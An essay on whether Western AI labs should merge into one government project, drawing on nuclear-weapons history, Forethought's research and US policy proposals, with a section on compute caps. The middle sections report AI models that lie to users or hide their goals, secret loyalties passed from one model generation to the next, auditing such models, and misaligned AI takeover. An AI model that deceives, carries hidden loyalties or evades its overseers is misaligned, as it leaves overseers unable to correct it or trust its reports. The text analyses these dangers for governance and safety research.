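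A May 1942 review of the reactor and three methods of separating uranium found no front runner, according to a history published by OSTI, the US energy department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Officials had asked for recommendations on every approach regardless of cost, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the reviewers recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible.

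The project dropped the centrifuge later that year. On December 28, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for the other three. A fifth method, liquid thermal diffusion, joined them in 1944.

| Route | How it works | What it contributed during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply | The final enrichment of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
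| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas seeps through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules pass slightly faster | Partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules drift toward the hot side of a narrow gap between a hot and a cold pipe | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |
| Reactors | Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium | Plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |
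| Centrifuge | Fast rotation pushes heavier molecules outward | None, though it later became the standard method of enrichment |

The three enrichment plants began as alternatives, any of which might have made bomb-grade uranium alone. By 1944 each was behind schedule or performing badly, so Groves linked them. Thermal diffusion did the first small step of the enrichment, gaseous diffusion carried it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed it. Rival companies could have arranged something similar by contract, but probably not while racing each other.

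Groves's organization could also change course quickly. In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the project's bomb design laboratory in New Mexico, found that plutonium from reactors would not work in the gun-type bomb they had planned, which fires one piece of material into another. Too many plutonium atoms split spontaneously, so the bomb would have blown itself apart early. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun and within weeks shifted most of its attention to implosion, which had begun as a small side project and uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides.

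This is much the kind of parallel research that Richard Nelson recommended. The Manhattan Project used graphite as the moderator in its plutonium reactors, but as a hedge it also started a heavy-water reactor in May 1944. Although this reactor was only a sideline, it held 5,678 liters of heavy water, four times as much as the German reactor at Haigerloch.

The centrally controlled Manhattan Project did overlook one useful method at first. The physicist Philip Abelson developed thermal diffusion while working for the Navy, outside Groves's organization, and the project showed little interest until Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested in 1944 that the method could supply the other plants. If Groves had controlled every American uranium experiment from the beginning, Abelson's might not have lasted long enough to be useful.

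The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to managing a quota, because it could usually get more of what it needed. A government history, *More Uranium Research*, notes that there was enough ore on hand to cover the projected need through mid-1944, with 1,200 tons of high-grade ore stored on Staten Island. The program eventually cost more than $2 billion, though the December 1942 plan had itemized only $500 million. Groves seldom had to take resources from one route to supply another, whereas the manager of a fixed compute quota would have to do so every time a project got more compute.

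### A second weapons laboratory

After the war the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the weapons program, and for some years Los Alamos was the only laboratory designing nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for a hydrogen bomb, thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly. He left in 1951 and campaigned for a second laboratory.

The AEC's scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, repeatedly opposed the idea. They thought that Los Alamos was making good progress and that a rival would compete with it for the few qualified physicists. Norris Bradbury, who now ran Los Alamos, agreed. Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, supported Teller, as did the Air Force, which was considering paying for its own laboratory. The AEC gave way, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952, with Herbert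 York, aged 30, as its first director.

The opponents of a second laboratory seemed to have been right. Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device on November 1, 1952, only two months after Livermore opened, so competition between the two laboratories doesn't explain that success. Livermore's first test, in March 1953, released about a tenth of the expected energy and left part of its steel tower standing. Its second, eleven days later, also fizzled. In 1954 Livermore tested a hydrogen design that yielded 110 kilotons instead of the expected yield of about a megaton.

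Livermore's first successful tests came in 1955. The next year, when the Navy wanted a missile that submarines could carry, Teller promised a much lighter warhead than Los Alamos's cautious estimates allowed. Livermore delivered it, and the Polaris missile went to sea in 1960. But a safety mechanism in the warhead turned out to be unreliable, and many of the warheads needed rebuilding.

Historians usually credit the rivalry with lighter and more compact warheads, and with a greater willingness to try unproven designs. York wrote that Livermore aimed for extremes, such as the smallest diameter or the least weight for a given yield, without waiting for the military to ask. The two laboratories could also check each other's work, which remains one of the main arguments for keeping both. It is hard to say how much of the progress came from competition, since Los Alamos was shrinking its warheads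 too and there is no way to observe what a single laboratory would have achieved in the 1950s.

York later came to think that this sort of technical enthusiasm had helped drive the arms race. A country that has accepted a cap to slow AI down could encourage the same enthusiasm if it gives quota to whichever lab has the best model.

### One owner is not one approach

In all three programs, the national government owned or controlled the important materials, but management and technical approach varied. Germany had several teams but used only one neutron moderator. The Manhattan Project pursued several approaches under one management. Los Alamos and Livermore shared an owner, the AEC, and a contractor, the University of California, but their directors decided separately what to design.

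A government could own the compute quota and still divide it between two labs with independent managers. A single management could move resources in weeks, as Los Alamos did in 1944, but it might also drop a good idea. Heisenberg ran the more prestigious German group and preferred plates, so if Germany had merged its two groups in 1942, it might have lost the other group's cube design.

An owner also has to be willing to use its power. Gerlach could have forced Heisenberg and Diebner to work together but didn't. Groves dropped the centrifuge and later connected plants that had started as rivals. The AEC kept Livermore open through three failed tests, which would not have been possible under a rule that gave the most resources to last year's best performer. That patience would be harder to justify if the compute quota were already fully used.

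### What survives of the nuclear comparison

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She writes that the comparison has become more popular than dozens of others and now appears everywhere, including in a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project-like program to acquire advanced AI. In her view, analysts of this comparison have paid too little attention to who has the authority to act, how safety differs between the two fields, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

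Her point about time is a good reason to distrust the Manhattan Project as a model for a country under a cap. Groves's organization aimed to build a bomb as fast as possible, and it pursued several routes at once because delay seemed more dangerous than waste. A country that has agreed to limit its compute has presumably decided that some delay is worthwhile. It could still fund several approaches under one owner without rushing, but people who call for a new Manhattan Project usually want the speed as well.

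The Haigerloch story applies even less well to AI, because a reactor has a threshold. It can't sustain a chain reaction with only 78% of the heavy water it needs. But a lab with a fifth of the compute quota would still train a useful model, though it would trail a pooled project by some months. Even if Koeth and Hiebert had been right about the cubes, their argument would be little help in deciding whether to merge AI labs, unless some important capability appears only above a certain size of training run.

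The organizational lessons are more reliable, because they don't depend on AI resembling a bomb. Managers of weapons and AI labs both have to decide how long to support a failing approach and when to move people off it. But weapons managers in the 1950s had a clearer test, since a device either exploded with roughly the predicted force or it didn't. An AI model can do well on capability tests and still be untrustworthy.

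Gibbons herself finds one part of the comparison useful, as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She acknowledges that a launch could kill multitudes within half an hour, while the harm from a model would come later, when people misuse it, and that no government has ever released nuclear weapons for the public to use and improve. A national project would only move decisions about releasing models from several chief executives to one director, or to the president.

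## Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several

Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might cope with very fast AI progress, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is still the most direct treatment of whether moving such decisions into one project would be wise. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note, and they are more confident that nobody should feel sure of the answer than they are in their own answer.

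Forethought uses "centralizing" to mean merging all the Western AGI projects or closing all but the leader. "Western" mostly means American. Forethought counts Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centers are in the United States, and it assumes AGI will come too soon for anyone outside the US and China to build it. It doesn't assume a cap on compute, so in its comparison a government that wanted a bigger project could buy more chips.

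### Racing at home and with China

A merger would end competition among Western companies, but Davidson and Hadshar think this might not reduce racing by much. Teams inside one project may still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivalry can also make AI safer, because it gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research so that they look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

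That last condition is doubtful. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* compared safe AI to ethically labeled goods, which change buying habits only a little. Davidson answered that customers gain personally from an AI that isn't working against them. The reader replied that an advanced model with bad goals would probably behave well in everyday use, so customers wouldn't notice a problem. In 2025 several companies released models that sometimes lied to users, and people switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Both Davidson and the reader became somewhat more pessimistic about customer pressure, though Davidson doubted that a typical government project would do much better.

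The effect on the race with China is harder to work out. Davidson and Hadshar think it depends mainly on the size of the American lead, because a country that is well ahead has time to stop and make its systems safe. Speeding up American AI could therefore reduce racing later. Pooling compute would allow bigger training runs, which might lengthen the lead and leave more time for a pause when AI is about to pass human ability.

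Several things could cancel that gain. China might pool its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the United States, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger to the public as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause the project, however long its lead.

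John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments that centralizing would slow progress massively, as he thought it had in nuclear fusion. He wrote that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until one faction won most of the funding for ever larger tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine hot gas with magnets. That left little money for other designs. Another reader thought that fusion was waiting for better magnets and electronics, and that this difficulty had led to the centralization. The example can't settle much, since nobody knows whether the neglected designs would have worked.

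A country that has accepted a cap might welcome a slower project. One author replied that this view was reasonable, but that bureaucracy is a bad way to slow down because it also makes people less competent at safety work.

### How a merger concentrates power

A merged project would have more compute and staff than any previous lab, but it would lose some of the pressures that discourage a lab from acting dishonestly. If a lab secretly biased its models toward its owners' interests today, researchers at a rival would have the skill to discover it and a commercial reason to publicize it, but after a merger they would work for the same director.

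A single project would also have less incentive to sell access to its AI. Competing companies have to offer better products sooner, to more people, for less money. One reader objected that a monopolist would want to sell, because it could charge far more than its costs. The authors agreed, but pointed out that a project with a big lead could sell weaker models at a high markup and keep its best ones for itself. Everyone else would then have much less capable AI than the project's leaders.

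A single project would also grow closer to the government. Davidson and Hadshar expect officials to work closely with AGI developers in any case, but the president can't give close attention to many companies. With one project, the government and the developer would become less independent of each other, and the project would gain access to state resources unrelated to AI.

Lawmakers could preserve some of these checks by requiring the project to let many companies sell its models, or by banning it from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would work as well as competition. Companies lose customers if they ignore their rivals, but a project that ignores a rule may only need a friendly official to change it.

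How much a merger would concentrate power depends on how concentrated it already is. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier and which research is permissible. If so, separate labs are a weak check on power, though five companies that can expose one another are still better than no check.

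### From concentrated power to a coup

Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden developed the most alarming part of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or report it. AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could make those people unnecessary.

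One danger is that leaders could openly have AI systems built to obey them. A head of state might insist that military robots follow presidential orders, and developers in a hurry might never decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal.

A second danger is a secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve an institution while working for one person. Suppose a chief executive replaces most of a lab's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. That generation designs the one after it, and the loyalty passes along until the military buys a system that has it. In experiments, researchers have already trained models that hide their goals. In 2025 the authors thought such deception was still basic and easy to discover. They also thought that hiding it in a major model would take so much technical work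 that colleagues would notice, but automating the research would remove those colleagues.

A few people might also keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into military systems or design weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government centralizes AI on national security grounds and lets only the president and a few officials use its best hacking tools. When the legislature resists the president, he uses the tools to disable some of the army's AI systems and turns the rest against his opponents.

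A single project makes a secret loyalty in an AI model harder to detect. Nobody outside the project would understand the newest techniques well enough to audit its models, and if the project audited itself, the AI systems it used might be disloyal too. Several labs of similar ability could instead have their systems monitor one another. The army could also buy from more than one lab, so that one corrupted model wouldn't control everything. Both safeguards work only if the underlying models are independent. If ten military contractors design their robots with the same lab's AI, they could all pass on the same secret loyalty.

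The danger remains with several labs, though. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that fierce competition might give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that as hacking ability spreads to rival labs and eventually to open models, fewer people would need to cooperate to disrupt a government at a critical moment. Restricting access would help against such attacks, but it would strengthen the position of the few people with access.

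Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, so the evidence consists of scenarios and small experiments. Forethought advises against centralizing unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and recommends building in protection against coups if a government centralizes anyway.

### Stealing the weights

Security is probably the best argument for one project. It would have fewer systems to defend, more money than any single lab, and access to the government's best protection. But a project that showed how much America cared about AGI might attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier. It might also employ more people than the labs it replaced combined, which would give spies more people to recruit. In one author's example, three labs with 100 employees each become a project of 1,000.

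Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging Western AI projects into one is more likely to keep model weights away from terrorists and minor states than from China. China is among the most capable attackers, and the merger would give it a stronger motive to steal the weights.

Several readers thought this underrated the weakest-link problem. A thief needs only one copy of an advanced model and can steal it from whichever lab is easiest to rob. In an example from *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three labs and an independent 50% chance at each, the chance of at least one theft is 88%. Even if dividing its effort lowers the attacker's chance at each lab to 33%, the chance of at least one theft is 70%. To be as safe as the single project, the three labs would each have to keep the chance of theft to about 21%.

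The reader made those numbers up, and the attacks may not be independent. If all three labs use the same security software, a flaw in it exposes all of them, but strong software also protects all of them. One author also replied that several labs don't need to match a single project's security, as long as each is secure enough. The author expected that the US government could provide very strong protection for two to five projects. That seems plausible for two or three labs, but less so for a long list of startups.

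Another reader objected to comparing the two arrangements on the same date. A pooled project would be more capable than separate labs at any given time, so thieves would want its model more. Because the risks depend mostly on capability, the reader argued, the single project should be compared with several labs when they later reach the same level. On this view, thieves would have the same incentive in both cases, and the single project would be better defended.

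The authors accepted part of this. They maintained that a merger would raise China's motivation even at a fixed level of capability, because it would suggest that the United States considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. The correction also supports splitting, because a comparison at fixed capability has to count the extra time before labs reach each level as a benefit. If efficiency improves 10× a year, five equal labs would reach each level about eight months after a pooled project, which gives everybody more time to secure the weights and study the risks.

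### The verdict, and who stays in control

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it. They also think the benefits are small, because regulation could handle much of the racing among American companies, the government could help several labs protect their model weights, and a merger would probably make the race with China worse.

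Forethought lists many ways it could be wrong. Regulation might fail, securing several labs might be impossible, or China might lack the chips to respond. It also believes that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen. Doing either well requires a competent government, so a country that would regulate its labs badly would probably run a national project badly too.

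A more basic objection is that people may not stay in control of the AI at all. If a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) takes over, it makes little difference how many companies or officials shared power before. One reader argued that if such a takeover is likely, what matters is the quality of the project that builds powerful AI first. The reader would rather see almost any human group in charge than have humanity lose control for good.

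Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that they haven't modeled how it compares with the risk from concentrated power. They have argued that even a much higher risk of misalignment wouldn't clearly favor a merger, because a more intense race with China would also raise the danger of an AI takeover. They have also questioned whether a human dictatorship would necessarily be better than an AI one.

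A project that makes a human coup easier may also make an AI takeover easier. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would give it an excellent chance to act on them.

In the same discussion, a reader raised the urn argument, that more projects mean more chances of disaster. Davidson answered that one responsible lab might make the others safer. It could find a way to align AI and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous behavior, or show that careful development can be profitable. The reader thought sharing a solution had about a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

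Their disagreement is about whether it is enough for one lab to solve alignment or whether every lab must. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 40% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, but the chance that all five do is only 1%. A single project with the same ability has a 40% chance by either standard. In the early discussion of a 2024 paper, Davidson wrote that one success would probably be enough for the next few years, but that every lab might need to succeed once superhuman AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. Models have become far more capable since then.

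### One trainer, many sellers

The discussion also produced a compromise in which a single body would do all the pretraining, test the results for catastrophic risks, and do whatever further training those jobs required. The law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would then adapt its models, build products on them and compete to sell access. Companies wouldn't race to train larger models, because only the central body could train them. That body also couldn't charge consumers monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying.

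The proposal leaves a lot of power with the central body. That body would make the AI agents that carry out its research, so its staff would have the most dangerous capability before anybody else. Because every company would build on the same model, a hidden loyalty in it might survive in all their products. Competing sellers would give the public better access, but they wouldn't replace independent developers who can check the model from the start.

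Training is also getting harder to separate from products. Later training now matters so much that the race could move to the companies. James Tillman describes a further difficulty in "Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling", a November 2026 essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter. Some recent models keep improving when they spend far more compute on a task than they used on nearly any task in training. A company with a large block of chips could therefore get a model to show abilities that the central body never saw in its tests.

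A later paper in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous AI abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Companies would have less reason to oppose such a project, but the paper's author isn't sure that developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones in practice.

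Davidson and Hadshar mention a milder measure than merging the labs. The leading lab would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. Under a fixed quota, with efficiency improving 10× a year, those models would be about a year old. This would limit the leader's advantage, but each sale would create another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

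### The same argument under a cap

A compute quota changes the part of the comparison about the race with China most. If a verified quota binds both countries, neither can respond to a merger of the other's labs by building more data centers. China could still merge its own labs, but with equal quotas and equally good management, neither country would gain a lead. If only the United States is capped, the lead matters more than it would without a cap, because merging its labs would be one of the few ways to keep up with China, which could go on buying chips.

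A mutual cap also weakens one of Forethought's reasons for opposing a merger. In the discussion, the authors agreed that a project created to make AI safe would alarm China less than one created to win, though they thought a safety project was less likely. A project set up to carry out an agreement might be a safety project. It could also pause to investigate a worrying result without a foreign rival adding chips in the meantime. But China might still distrust it, since a government that had put all its chips under one management could break the agreement more quickly.

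A compute cap makes theft more tempting. Training a frontier model uses up quota, while copying one doesn't, so a thief gets the benefit of a large training run and needs compute only to use the model. This strengthens the case for having few places to attack. The argument applies to algorithms as well as weights, since labs under a cap compete largely on algorithms.

The danger of a coup remains even if China has accepted the same cap. A cap would delay the most dangerous capabilities and limit how many copies of a model anyone could run, which would give legislators and courts more time to prepare. But the law would also bar anyone outside the national project from starting a lab that could act as a check on it.

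However, labs that share a quota are less independent than labs in an open market, because whoever allocates the compute can cut a lab's share to punish it for exposing wrongdoing. Several labs would be a much better check if the law fixed their shares for some years and let them challenge a cut in court.

Customers' access could also suffer. If the quota covers all AI compute, every chip-hour used to serve customers is unavailable for research. A single project with no competitors could easily neglect its customers. Separate companies would still want revenue from customers, but it would matter less to them if it couldn't buy more chips.

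Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. That position has appeal under a cap. If efficiency improves 10× a year, two labs with half the quota each would trail a pooled project by less than four months, compared with eight months for five labs. To keep the total chance of theft at 50%, each of the two labs would have to limit its own chance to 29%, compared with 13% for each of five. The country would also have a second group of experts able to examine the first group's models, provided the two labs didn't answer to the same official.

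## Proposals for one US government project and how it would be overseen

People discussing a single national AI project usually mention three American texts. Only the first, published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that the labs will merge. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a program to build AGI but did not mention a merger. In 2025 two consultants described a partnership between the government and the labs but did not specify who would own what. All three treat beating China as the goal and assume that the United States can keep buying chips, so a country under a compute cap could follow only part of their advice.

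### A merger, a set of contracts and a partnership

Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that looked for ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and soon afterward he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on where AI was heading. In its chapter *The Project*, he predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

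He expects something like the defense department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture among cloud companies, labs and the government, and doubts that the researchers will become military employees. He suggests that the Senate confirm the top officials, because the wartime Manhattan Project was secret even from Congress and the vice president. Once the most dangerous period is over, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

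Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project is that no private company can keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence. He thinks this is almost enough by itself to require one. He also thinks superintelligence will be a weapon, and that a country should no more leave it to a chief executive than let companies hold nuclear arsenals. His third argument is that competing labs can't easily slow down for safety, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to do so. He presents all this mainly as a forecast. He isn't sure the project would be competent, and he complains that hardly anybody has worked out its checks and balances.

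The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else as its first key recommendation. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give the items they need a "DX" rating, the highest for defense orders, so suppliers would have to fill orders for those items before any others.

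Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the design to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan and Apollo programs had also worked through contracts with industry. A president could therefore follow the recommendation by hiring five competing labs, so the recommendation is weak support for merging them. When asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

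*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) focuses far more on how a project could fail. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers and former special forces operators. They blacked out many passages before publishing. One of the special forces operators, who toured a $2 billion data center, thought a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of it, and the site's head of security guessed repairs would take six months to a year.

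The report acknowledges that the government has to fix weaknesses like that whether it has one project or several. It bases its case for a project more on the view that labs won't pay for enough security, or for research on controlling superintelligence, because neither earns them much.

Harris and Harris concluded that if one department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and preventing nuclear proliferation. But most of the specialists they asked, including people in government, thought officials would run such a project badly from day to day. The companies would therefore do the work, and the department would supervise them, closely monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

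The report also proposes a mix of public and private funding. The big cloud companies were forecast to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, so the government could hardly pay for everything. Investors would keep funding capabilities and share the profits from any model the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight. A footnote suggests dividing the revenue according to what each lab was worth when they merged, so the Harrises seem to have had a merger in mind as one possibility.

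### What came true and what didn't

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well. He expected AI to surpass people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and by late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach (2026) checked how the predictions stood in May 2026. Aschenbrenner had said that models would soon master a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The best score was then about 60%, and a Google model has since reached 94%. He was also early to say that electricity would limit data center construction.

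Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done much worse. Dubach found that the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coalition. The government had not created a project under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first. It had also loosened its controls on chip exports, although Aschenbrenner had expected a security crackdown. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some powerful chips to China in return for a 25% charge.

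The proposals had two partial successes. The defense department gave Anthropic a $200 million contract, and a November 2025 executive order called the Genesis Mission, written in the language of the Manhattan Project, put the energy department's laboratories to work on AI for science. Neither merged any AI labs. Leicht had argued in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, an early response to the essay, that a decisive government response was implausible at the time it would matter. So far, his view has been more accurate than the essay's.

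Aschenbrenner thought the government would take over the labs once officials could see what AI could do. The capabilities have arrived roughly on schedule, but the labs are still separate companies. He may still be right, since his dates run to 2028 and a debate over nationalizing the labs began in 2026.

The insiders who spoke to Harris and Harris were also fairly good at predicting the technology. In early 2025, some said AI already wrote as much as half of their lab's code and would write three-quarters by the end of the year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. This record is a reason to take the advocates' views on AI capabilities seriously, but it is little evidence of whether a merged lab would work.

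### What a cap would leave of the compute estimate

In 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known run at the time.

The estimate comes from two calculations. The first uses the Apollo program's peak share of US economic output, about 0.8%, which would now be $244 billion a year. Three years of that spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second starts with the AI hardware already in the United States, worth about $99 billion, and adds new purchases averaging $230 billion a year. This comes to the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

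Most of that hardware didn't exist yet, and a cap would forbid the country to add it. The estimate breaks down roughly like this:

| What the project does | Largest training run |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Grok 3, the largest run so far) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Pools US compute and gives the largest run the usual share | About 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Pools US compute and gives all of it to one run for 100 days | About 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
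| Also buys new chips until the end of 2027 | 2 × 10²⁹ |

The second row multiplies the Grok 3 run by four to five, Berg and Ho's figure for pooling alone. The third converts the $99 billion into computing power using the price and efficiency they assume for H100s. The result is rough because much of the hardware was older and the $99 billion allows for depreciation.

Pooling the existing chips would therefore have given the project about 1% of the compute in the estimate, or about 8% if the country had stopped every other use of AI for more than three months. Labs have since bought many more chips, and at the end of 2025 the five largest American developers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. By the same method, they could do a 100-day training run of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A cap at that level would allow a very large model, but one trained with only a fifth of the compute in the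 estimate.

Berg and Ho thought that pooling alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year, at a time when compute was growing quickly. Under a fixed quota, pooling would increase the size of training runs once, and they would not grow afterward. Berg and Ho also warned that developers have to work up to a much larger run through a series of experiments, which take time however many chips the project has.

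A cap would make other parts of the proposals less useful too. A DX rating could divert chips from other American users, but it couldn't raise the total. But the funding problem that worried Harris and Harris would shrink, because nobody would need to find hundreds of billions of dollars a year for new data centers. The government would mainly have to compensate the owners of the chips it took over.

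### Winning the race, on the advocates' own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing to build superintelligence while accepting the main premises of those who favor it. They assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

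If so, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Either country might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. The United States would avoid this danger only in one of three cases. Its rivals might not realize what was at stake, which contradicts the assumptions. The project might stay secret, but Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked thought its energy use would give it away. Or the rivals might believe they could win, which would require a close race.

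Katzke and Futerman see two more dangers. If people lost control of an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it would also be a mortal threat to the country that built it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that loss of control. Even under human control, the AI would give a few people overwhelming power within that country.

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want a long lead, so that developers have time to stop and solve problems. But a longer lead also gives a rival more reason to attack, which is a difficulty for anyone who supports a single project on safety grounds. The Harrises openly accept some of that risk, and would tie the project to operations that slow down Chinese AI.

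Katzke and Futerman think countries can avoid the race because it is a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back and each races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspections could be enough to prevent the race in a trust dilemma, because each government mainly needs proof that the other isn't cheating.

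The Harrises report that none of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and that chips able to prove compliance were still years away. Katzke and Futerman's answer depends partly on a superintelligence project being easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now, since labs use the same kinds of chips to train their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers. A quota on all AI compute would partly avoid this problem.

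Their argument is also weaker if AI brings a gradual advantage rather than a decisive one. The United States might then want a lead that China would dislike but wouldn't go to war over. But being first would also matter less, which would weaken the case for merging the labs.

### Company, national and allied projects compared

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds a third option, a partnership led by the United States that includes allied countries and the companies. He ranks it against private projects and a purely national one, with 1 as the best:

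| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people can accept it as fair) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (no release before rigorous testing) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial (less racing) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful (less risk of war) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The national project ranks first only on security. If all seven criteria count equally, its ranks add up to 16, the same as for private projects, while the allied project's add up to 10 (lower is better). Adding ranks is crude, and the ranks are Belfield's own judgments, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Still, the national project's lead on security fits the case made by Aschenbrenner and the Harrises, whose main argument is also about theft. People who worry more about war or abuse of power would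 reach a different conclusion from the same table.

Belfield's allied project would look a bit like the F-35 fighter program, which the United States led while its partners shared costs and got more limited access. The US government would make the final decisions, but it would have to tell allies about training runs in advance, and they could withdraw if they objected. The allies would have some leverage because Dutch and Taiwanese companies are essential to making advanced chips. Belfield thinks this arrangement would produce more debate than a secret national project and would make a surprise attack harder to plan.

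He considers outright nationalization very unlikely. Buying the companies would cost trillions, taking them without fair payment would provoke years of lawsuits, and the government has little recent experience running anything similar.

Cost-sharing, one of Belfield's main reasons for including allies, matters less if nobody can build new clusters. A cap would also raise a problem that Belfield didn't have to consider, because allies with separate quotas could pool them in a joint project and train a much larger model than China could under its own. China would be very unlikely to agree to a cap that allowed this, so the agreement would probably have to count the allies as one country or forbid them to pool their quotas.

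### Seven safety features for a single project

Supporters of one project often say that it would be easier to oversee than half a dozen companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives the most detailed account of what that oversight would involve. She takes no position on whether to centralize. She asks what could make a government project less dangerous if it happened, and proposes seven features:

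1. Rules for passing warnings upward, including a channel for dissent.
2. Procedures for pausing the work.
3. A board with binding authority.
4. An internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates risk.
5. An office that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, including an attempted coup by people in the project.
6. A program to develop ways of verifying international agreements.
7. A plan that limits how far AI may take over the project's research.

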